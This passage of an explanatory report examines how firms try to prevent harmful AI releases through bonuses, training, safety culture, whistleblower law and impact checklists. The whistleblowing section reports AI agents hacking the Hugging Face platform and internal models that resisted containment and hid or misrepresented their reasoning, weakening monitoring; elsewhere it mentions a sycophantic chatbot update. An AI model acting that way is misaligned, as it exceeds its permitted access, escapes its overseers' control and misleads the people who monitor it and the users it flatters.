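Caetano and colleagues also suggest removing heavily conflicted people from key design decisions. In the lending example, the firm could give the checks to a colleague on a flat salary and forbid the manager to ship without those checks. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. But the colleague may know less about the system and depend on the manager for information. Someone who gets no credit for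 a release but takes the blame for a failure may also hold back harmless products.

### Safety bonuses in practice

Microsoft tied executives' pay to security after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts in 2023 and a government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that from July, a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. A committee of Microsoft's board would assess each executive. The committee's judgement is harder to game than a count of breaches, but outsiders can't easily tell how strict it is. The scheme covered the whole leadership at once, leaving no comparison group, so a later improvement in Microsoft's security could have other causes.

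Bonuses based on a formula can reward the wrong thing. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its next annual statement to shareholders, the company called 2010 its best year for safety and awarded executives safety bonuses. The formula combined the rate of recorded incidents with a measure of their potential severity, and both can improve in a year that includes a disaster. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low number of incidents could make the same mistake, because avoiding a hundred minor errors would outweigh one release that harmed thousands of people.

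Workers may also leave injuries unreported. Pransky and colleagues surveyed workers at industrial plants for *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999). Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of one. Some workers feared reprisals, and managers' desire for zero reported injuries also made reporting harder. The survey does not separate the effect of bonuses from these other pressures.

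Few studies have directly tested safety bonuses. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed the research. Experts warned that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting, but only two of the studies the report identified had tested for such an effect, and neither found one. The risk is plausible and consistent with theory, but the evidence that bonuses themselves suppress reports is weaker than the warnings suggest.

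The danger may be greater with AI, because staff often have to decide whether an odd output counts as an incident. A firm could instead reward people for reporting near misses, provided it did not treat a rise in reports as a sign of failure.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most direct evidence on AI developers comes from a field experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), which gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job under randomly assigned conditions. Most were attending a bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework, while 60 were freelancers hired online. The bootcamp participants had worked for an average of 1.2 years, but 31% had been software engineers at well-known companies. The freelancers averaged almost four years of experience.

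Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics performance from the biographical details on a job application. The training data came from the OECD's survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 other people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers compared these predictions with the people's actual test scores. They also fed the algorithms pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether gender changed the prediction.

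The control group received an unrepresentative sample. The trial's registration for *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes it as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women. Another group received a representative sample. The remaining two groups received the same data as the control group, along with some help.

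| Training data | Help given | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly through lower variance |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but worse algorithms overall than with the reminder alone |

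The researchers also randomised incentives within every group. According to the registration, students were assigned one of two pass marks and one of two rates of extra credit for gains in accuracy. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Engineers with skewed data were still graded on a representative population, so they would lose marks if their algorithm misjudged women. Firms can rarely tie incentives this closely to the outcome they want, and a bonus for shipping is tied to it much less closely.

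Bias in the predictions came mostly from bias in the data. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' behaviour, because those who had it worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), an account of a talk by Cowgill, describes data, effort and incentives as complements. An extra hour of work achieves more with good data, so engineers have more reason to put it in. A firm that offers bonuses for fairness but gives its engineers a poor sample should therefore expect the bonuses to achieve less.

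The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by reducing their variance (scatter) rather than their bias (consistent error in one direction). Suppose a woman's true score is 250 and three engineers' algorithms predict 220, 240 and 260. The average prediction is 240, which underrates her by 10 points. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their algorithms might predict 235, 240 and 245. The average squared error falls from 367 to 117, but the average prediction is still 10 points too low. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

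The short paper explained, without jargon, how to correct for a skewed sample. One standard method is to give more weight to underrepresented people. For instance, if high-scoring women appear at a fifth of their true frequency, the engineer can count each of them five times. Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and the group as a whole produced worse algorithms than the group that got only the reminder. Those who understood the paper may have been better engineers to begin with, so their results probably overstate what it would do for other engineers.

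This is a reason for managers to get representative data rather than ask every engineer to correct for its absence, because one person can fix a shared data set once, while guidance has to work on each engineer separately.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities or low scorers on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. But men's prediction errors were more likely to coincide with other men's than with women's, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. This supports mixed teams only if the members make separate predictions and then combine them. The experiment did not test whether diversity helps when a team builds a single model together, as many teams do.

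The sizes of all these effects are somewhat uncertain. The four-page conference version gives the one-third share but describes most of the other results only in words. Cowgill's May 2026 CV still lists the study as a 2020 conference paper (Cowgill, 2026), and no replication seems to have appeared. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of the results may be specific to their setting. They measured what engineers built, whereas a manager deciding whether to approve a release faces different pressures, including a deadline and colleagues who want to ship.

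### Codes of ethics and compulsory courses

A code of ethics is about as easy to introduce as a reminder, and most large employers have one. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

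About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based mainly on the ACM code of ethics and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, on topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and taking the company's source code home. For each one, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

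The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. The result held when McNamara and colleagues excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

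The test had limits. It compared a detailed code with a general statement, because the control group had also heard that the company valued ethics. The choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants. The study could also easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, answers to an evenly split question would have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, even before correcting for 11 comparisons. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

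A much larger test of training, in computer security, measured how people behaved in their ordinary work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They sent more than 19,500 employees ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to trick people into clicking a link. The study examined both the compulsory annual security course and "embedded" training, which shows employees a lesson when they fall for a simulated email.

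The annual course had no detectable effect. Mirian explained in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work* (2025) that employees who had recently taken it were as likely to click on a phishing link as those who had taken it 8 to 12 months earlier. That comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year without fading, but such a benefit seems unlikely.

Embedded training achieved little more. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%, and KPBS reports that some trained employees were more likely to click than untrained ones. About 75% of people spent a minute or less on the lessons, and a third closed the page without engaging with it, according to HR Dive. The same material might help people who studied it carefully, but employers can't assume that staff will do so, and the trial measured the effect on ordinary staff during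 a working day.

The trial applies better to staff who use AI tools than to those who build them. Someone who relies on a chatbot's summary makes many quick judgements between other tasks, much like a nurse clearing an inbox, whereas an engineer choosing what a model should predict has days to think and can ask for help. The trial is also a reason to distrust completion rates, since an employer that recorded only who finished the annual course would have learned nothing about who clicked.

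### Learning on the job

A course for everyone has to stay general, but developers, managers and directors make different decisions about an AI system, so Caetano and colleagues set out what each group should learn. Developers should be able to turn an ethical aim into a mathematical measure and know what the measure leaves out. A system's owner should be able to weigh that aim against commercial ones when they conflict. Members of a review committee should be able to judge whether the design matches its stated purpose, and directors should know when the organisation should not use AI at all. Before building the health-risk score, a developer with this training might have asked whether the cost of a patient's care was a fair measure of medical need.

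There is some evidence that practical lessons improve AI workers' knowledge. *I'm Not Confident in Debiasing AI Systems Since I Know Too Little* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested two hands-on tutorials about gender bias with 18 researchers, developers, product managers and students. In one, learners ran a hiring model trained on records in which employers had turned down well-performing women. They compared its decisions with those of a model trained on fairer records, then edited the data and watched the predictions change. Afterwards they answered more knowledge questions correctly and felt more confident about reducing bias.

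Zhou and colleagues did not follow the participants back to work, so we don't know from the study whether they built fairer systems. Confidence could even mislead them. The hiring tutorial taught them to leave gender out of the model's inputs, a common practice that often fails because other inputs act as substitutes for gender. The health-risk score didn't use race and still disadvantaged Black patients. A good lesson would include that failure, so that learners see the method's limits as well as how to apply it.

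Real cases may influence people more than principles do. In the ACM experiment, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, a statistically significant difference from the other students (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their own decisions with the consequences of similar ones in the news. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Those who followed such stories may already have cared more about ethics, or may have recognised the answer the researchers would approve of.

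*Behavior Matters* (2024) describes a way to put such cases in front of people as they work. In its illustration, a researcher modifies the notebooks in which data scientists write and run their code to show stories of women whose loan applications a model has repeatedly rejected, with links to read more. The notebooks also ask the data scientists to state their goals as they go. The paper does not test this approach. The closest experimental evidence comes from Cowgill and colleagues, whose reminder also reached engineers during the task. It improved accuracy but did little to reduce bias.

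The case for role-specific training is therefore reasonable, but it rests on small studies and indirect comparisons. None of these studies compared the systems people built after a role-specific course with those built after a general one. The evidence against short, general courses is stronger, at least for the quick decisions that the San Diego trial measured. Specialised material can also go unused. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, most of the engineers did not use guidance that was relevant to their exact task.

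### What European law requires

The European Union has made some AI training a legal duty. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The original text required them to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025). AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

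The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, softened the duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must consider what their staff already know, the setting in which staff will use the system and the people it will affect, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

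Training is still compulsory. The Council, which represents member states' governments, had wanted to make it voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted more detailed requirements. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the compromise a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a set result. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

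According to the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the duty covers organisations of any size, including those that only use chatbots, but they don't have to run a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. The regulator recommends, but doesn't require, starting with the basics, moving on to the systems the organisation uses and finishing with training for particular roles. However, a firm that gave its engineers and receptionists identical lessons might struggle to show that it had considered what each group already knew.

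The Bundesnetzagentur also advises employers to record the type, content and length of their training and who took part. Such records could matter in a dispute, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. They would not show whether the training worked, but the regulator also recommends regular evaluation. The San Diego trial suggests that employers could do this by putting a faulty AI output into people's normal work and counting how many notice.

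## Does a culture of speaking up stop harmful releases?

Bonuses and courses influence individuals, but whether someone reports a problem also depends on how colleagues and managers treated the last person who did. Even when people speak up, their warnings may have no effect. OpenAI's managers launched the GPT-4o update even though testers had voiced doubts about it.

An organisation has a safety culture when its staff share the norm of reporting risks and stopping work when those risks are serious. Psychological safety is a narrower idea, which the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson applied to work teams in 1999. Members of a psychologically safe team believe they can raise concerns and admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. In her 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described an opposite pattern, which she called the normalisation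 of deviance. Staff see a system behave in a way its design doesn't allow, nothing terrible follows, and they come to treat the fault as normal.

### How a known risk fails to stop a launch

A known risk stops a launch only if four things happen: someone recognises it as a danger, they say so, the warning reaches a person with the authority to stop the launch, and that person accepts a delay. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only 41% of known risks would then stop a launch. If everyone felt completely free to speak up and always did so, the figure would rise only to 51%, because the other three steps could still fail.

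The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of its booster rockets. Cold weather made the rubber slow to close a gap, and hot gas burned through one joint.

Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but those shuttles had returned safely, and people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come to accept some damage as normal. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and withdrew the advice, although engineers still objected. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval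 did not hear about the dispute.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, introduced in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' instruction. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Congressional investigators found that people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the system. Boeing did not give the simulator result to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that certified the aircraft. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, blame business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators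 that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about.

The warning at Thiokol reached managers but didn't persuade them, whereas a crucial test result at Boeing never reached the regulator. More psychological safety might have helped some of Boeing's staff to press their concerns, but Thiokol's engineers were already arguing openly with their customer. The engineers lacked a way to make their objection affect the decision, such as a formal escalation route to the officials who approved the launch.

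### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers, incentives and regulators. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in harmful ways. For example, a hospital might introduce a medical chatbot that meets its accuracy target and rely on nurses to catch the remaining errors. If a busy nurse misses a dangerous recommendation, the hospital may blame the nurse, although it designed a job in which someone would eventually miss one. Good scores on tests of bias or accuracy are necessary, but they can't establish that a deployment is safe.

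They apply the same reasoning to culture. Engineers often talk about culture as though a company could install it like an operating system, a habit the sociologist Susan Silbey had criticised. Culture affects which actions staff see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out. A junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but the objection will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

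Kroll and colleagues still recommend several practices, on the condition that people with power act on the results:

- **Critics with real influence.** Some staff should have the job of questioning safety claims and tracing how a system could fail. They need independence, access to information and protection from retaliation. Experiments on teams have found that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know that the dissent is only a formality.
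- **Rehearsing failure.** In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons, which lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Engineers can also deliberately introduce faults into a running system to practise recovering from them.
- **Learning from near misses.** Organisations should investigate small irregularities and use the findings to improve the system instead of looking for someone to punish.
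- **Traceable decisions.** Records should link a system's behaviour to the decisions that produced it, so that investigators can work out what went wrong.

One example of a company binding itself in advance comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A team might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When outages have used up this "error budget", the team delays new features. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can then point to a limit that managers have already accepted.

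Such a budget would be harder to set for many AI harms. Outages are easy to measure and cost the company money, whereas a biased score may go unnoticed for years and mostly hurt other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that companies need outside pressure, such as regulation, to motivate them when safety conflicts with their interests.

Their advice is also hard to test. They criticise AI companies for "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", but offer little evidence that their own recommendations reduce harm from AI, and they call validating governance practices an open research problem. Their examples are disasters, but plenty of organisations with rushed schedules and timid staff have never had one. They also say that practices such as premortems work only inside a safety culture, so a defender can explain any failed premortem by saying the culture was not good enough. Testing the claim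 requires a measure of culture that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Mapping who controls what can make the advice more concrete. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted an established method of hazard analysis to AI. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive, and then looks for actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. For the GPT-4o update, the diagram would show that the managers who controlled the launch received no measure of sycophancy, which made approving it an unsafe action. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on an infection warning for premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators. They identified possible hazards but did not measure whether acting on them reduced harm.

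### What workplace studies have measured

Researchers usually study safety culture by measuring safety climate, which is employees' perception of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. They give workers a questionnaire and correlate the scores with safe behaviour or injuries. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies from workplaces such as steel mills, hospitals and oil platforms. A better safety climate was associated with safer behaviour, with correlations of about 0.5, and less strongly with fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations of −0.14 for individual workers and −0.39 for whole groups. Squaring the last two figures shows that climate can account for about 2% of the variation in accidents and injuries between individuals and 15% between groups.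 In the studies of individuals, 92% of the measures of behaviour and injuries came from the workers themselves, so a worker's general mood could have influenced both these answers and those about climate.

Most of the studies measured climate and safety at about the same time, so it is unclear which affected the other. Workers who have just seen colleagues get hurt may conclude that management doesn't care about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the climate questionnaire from those that counted injuries before it.

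| What the studies compared | Correlation | Likely range across workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A group's climate score and its later injuries | −0.24 | −0.65 to 0.18 |
| A group's injuries and its later climate score | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.08 |
| Perceived management commitment and later injuries | −0.30 | −0.41 to −0.18 |

Injuries predicted later safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted later injuries. A good climate could still help prevent injuries, but a simple correlation between the two would exaggerate its effect. In some workplaces, a good climate score may not predict fewer injuries. The most dependable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety. Scores for safety reporting, the part of climate closest to speaking up, had the same average correlation with later injuries, but that average came from only three samples.

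Under-reporting, which makes safety bonuses risky, also distorts these figures. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit that suggested up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. If staff at one factory report nine of 10 injuries, while staff at another are more afraid and report only eight of 20, the second factory looks safer. Persuading its staff to speak up could make its record look worse even if injuries did not increase.

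Experiments give better evidence about cause, but Christian and colleagues' collection includes few of them. One is Dov Zohar's 2002 study at an equipment-maintenance centre. Zohar interviewed workers about how often their supervisors discussed safety with them, and gave the supervisors weekly feedback based on the answers. More senior managers received the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, and in their groups minor injuries fell and climate scores rose. Supervisors in the control groups did not change how often they discussed it. The experiment covered one site and can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of pressure from senior managers. But it suggests that managers can improve a safety climate by changing specific, measurable behaviour.

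Outside enforcement may also help. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces than in others (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). Results varied greatly between studies, and the two newer ones combined showed a reduction of only 11%.

Applying these findings to AI requires some caution. A steelworker who ignores a hazard may get hurt, but an engineer who approves a faulty credit model is unlikely to be refused credit by it. Questionnaires about slips and cuts may also reveal little about rare disasters. The research supports looking at what managers do when safety requires them to give something up, but it gives no estimate of how many harmful AI releases a better culture would prevent.

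### Speaking up at AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies often know about risks before anyone outside does. In 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Such agreements silence people after they leave, when they no longer have a job to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

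In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They pointed out that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

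A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. The company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied it. Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. These details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), a commentary strongly critical of OpenAI.

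Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

Either account could be true. AI companies have good reasons to protect secrets, including details that would help attackers, and staff acting out of concern for safety can still break the rules. But colleagues who can't tell which account is true may decide it is safer to say less to outside evaluators. Nobody has published data on whether this happened. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce the uncertainty, whichever account is true.

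The following month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a wider disagreement inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it, which weakens a method researchers use to monitor them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

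OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

Two dozen sources can't show what share of thousands of employees holds these views, and people with strong fears may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the warnings have evidently reached the companies' leaders. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief executive has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, these leaders know about the objections,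 but it is uncertain whether they will accept the drawbacks of acting on them. Holding back a release would also not remove the danger, because unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. Developers of the most capable models may not use contracts or policies to stop covered staff from reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate, but journalists and independent evaluators are not listed as recipients (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

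Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. Sharing reports with officers and directors addresses the problem at Thiokol, where an objection went no further than middle managers. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

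SB 53's protection for whistleblowers has gaps. Staff can report a developer for hiding a critical safety incident or making false statements about its safety framework. But only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents are explicitly protected when they report catastrophic risks, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. These are risks that endanger at least 50 lives or threaten $1 billion in damage, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. An engineer on another team who found such a risk might not qualify, nor would a tester who thought a chatbot flattered its users too much. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' doubts about the law after late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

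External reports also require "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer a test of good faith, which the law applies only to the internal channel. A good-faith test would protect more people who turn out to be wrong, which matters because staff often have to report before they have proof. But it would also send regulators more false alarms. Someone has to assess the reports, and the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

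The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It mainly covers breaches of law, so it may not cover a serious risk that no rule forbids. American employees may report to European authorities, but European law may do little to protect them if they are fired in the United States.

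In the United States, whistleblower protection outside California depends mostly on general laws. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for a federal law, argue that it should cover dangers that are not yet illegal. They cite the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination and not because of her objections, but she denied the charge. Better protection would give her a clearer way to test the company's explanation, though it would not settle such a dispute by itself.

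### What affected people notice

Employees can report only the problems they notice, and people outside the company may notice others. Wikipedia's editors helped develop ORES, a machine-learning service that flags edits likely to be damaging. They collected its mistakes, tested early versions, adjusted settings and relabelled training data. Italian editors found that ORES was treating "ha", Italian for "has", as typed laughter. Kroll and colleagues say that this participation resolved many errors and biases, but only because the project gave editors the power to change the system.

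Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the US AI industry by Kallina and co-authors, which found that firms mostly consulted people about commercially useful matters and usually started late in development. The firms rarely consulted people who were affected by a system but didn't use it. These people often have the most to report. The patients whom the health-risk score passed over never used the software, and a casual worker could have warned Robodebt's designers about income averaging.

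## Do checklists and impact questionnaires find harms before release?

A company that relies on staff to speak up learns about a risk only if someone notices it and is willing to raise it. With a checklist or questionnaire, every team answers the same questions at a set point before release, so nobody has to interrupt a launch to ask them.

Some checklists help people confirm steps they already know. A pilot knows how to set the flaps for take-off but uses a checklist to avoid forgetting. Each item has a right answer that the co-pilot can check. An impact questionnaire is meant to make people imagine harms that nobody has written down yet, which is harder. A developer can answer every question honestly and still miss a harm that later occurs.

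*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI developers should learn more from structural engineering than from aviation. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the people involved in a project have met and discussed its risks, many of which they can't know in advance. Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a process for assessing risks. A team can truthfully answer yes to that question without having found any harms.

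### Ranking job applicants

Caetano and colleagues provide one questionnaire on whether AI suits a task and another on the harms it could cause. Suppose a retailer gets 40,000 job applications a year and wants a model to rank them, so that recruiters read only the top tenth. Developers would train the model on the records of 6,000 past recruits and their managers' ratings of their work.

Of the seven questions in the suitability questionnaire, three are labelled "critical", one "recommended" and three "caution". A bad answer to a critical question is a good reason to stop the project until the answer changes, though Caetano and colleagues don't set a rule for stopping. Bad answers to the other questions call for more work.

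| Question, in short | Label | The retailer's answer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we measure success? | Critical | Only partly. Managers' ratings may reflect favouritism | Stop until there is a measure the retailer would defend in public |
| Are there clear limits on what the system may do? | Critical | Only a policy of "treating applicants fairly" | Stop until the policy becomes limits that developers can test |
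| Can we detect side effects? | Critical | No. Recruiters never meet the people ranked low | Stop until recruiters also interview a random sample of them |
| Do we have plenty of good data? | Recommended | Yes for shop staff, no for head office | Start with shop staff |
| Are we trying to infer causes? | Caution | Perhaps. The model must judge kinds of people the retailer has rarely hired | Test it separately on those applicants |
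| Do conditions change quickly? | Caution | Yes. More applicants now use chatbots to write their applications | Recheck accuracy every few months |
| Must we explain decisions? | Caution | Yes. Rejected applicants may ask for reasons | Prefer a model that recruiters can explain |

One testable limit for "fair treatment" is a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If the tool shortlists 10% of men, it should shortlist at least 8% of women. But Madaio, Stark and colleagues, in *AI Fairness Checklist*, warn that looking at each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to more than one. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool shortlists 130 white women, 130 Black men, 70 white men and 70 Black women. The rate is 10% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants,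 so comparing by sex or race alone shows no difference, even though Black women are little more than half as likely as white women to be shortlisted.

The harms questionnaire has eight open questions. They cover the system's purpose, the behaviour it rewards, how many people it affects and how often, and the worst and most significant harms from single and repeated encounters. Most also call for attention to disadvantaged groups.

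The retailer might realise that the tool rewards applicants for copying phrases from the job advert, which favours people who can afford coaching. Developers can test whether pasted phrases raise a score and correct for them. The question about repeated encounters leads to a more serious problem. If many retailers buy the same tool and it underrates people who took time off for illness, they could all reject those people, while each retailer sees only its own rejection. Developers can score pairs of applications that are identical except for the career break. If the break lowers the score and they can't fix it, the retailer should not release the tool.

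If the retailer is relying on recruiters to check the ranking, it needs to test whether those checks work. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a British civil service guide from Government Communications, gives an invented example. A hiring manager has to check an AI tool's scores before choosing whom to interview, but she changes none of them because each comes with a plausible reason. If every manager does the same, the check becomes a "tick box" exercise and any bias in the tool goes uncorrected.

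Past failures also reveal gaps in the questionnaires. Neither includes a direct question about whether the planned use is lawful, which was the decisive issue in Robodebt. Caetano and colleagues leave that to a separate legal analysis. The developer of the health-risk score could have confidently answered yes to the first critical question, because the software predicted cost well. A more useful question would have been how a very ill patient could get a low score. OpenAI's staff knew about the risk of sycophancy before ChatGPT's flattering update, so a questionnaire would have helped only if it had led someone to build a test for it.

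### How AI teams use a fairness checklist

Madaio and colleagues designed their 2020 checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through interviews and workshops. It covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after launch. Many items begin with words such as "scrutinize" or "define". None has a pass mark, because participants feared that teams would game a numerical target.

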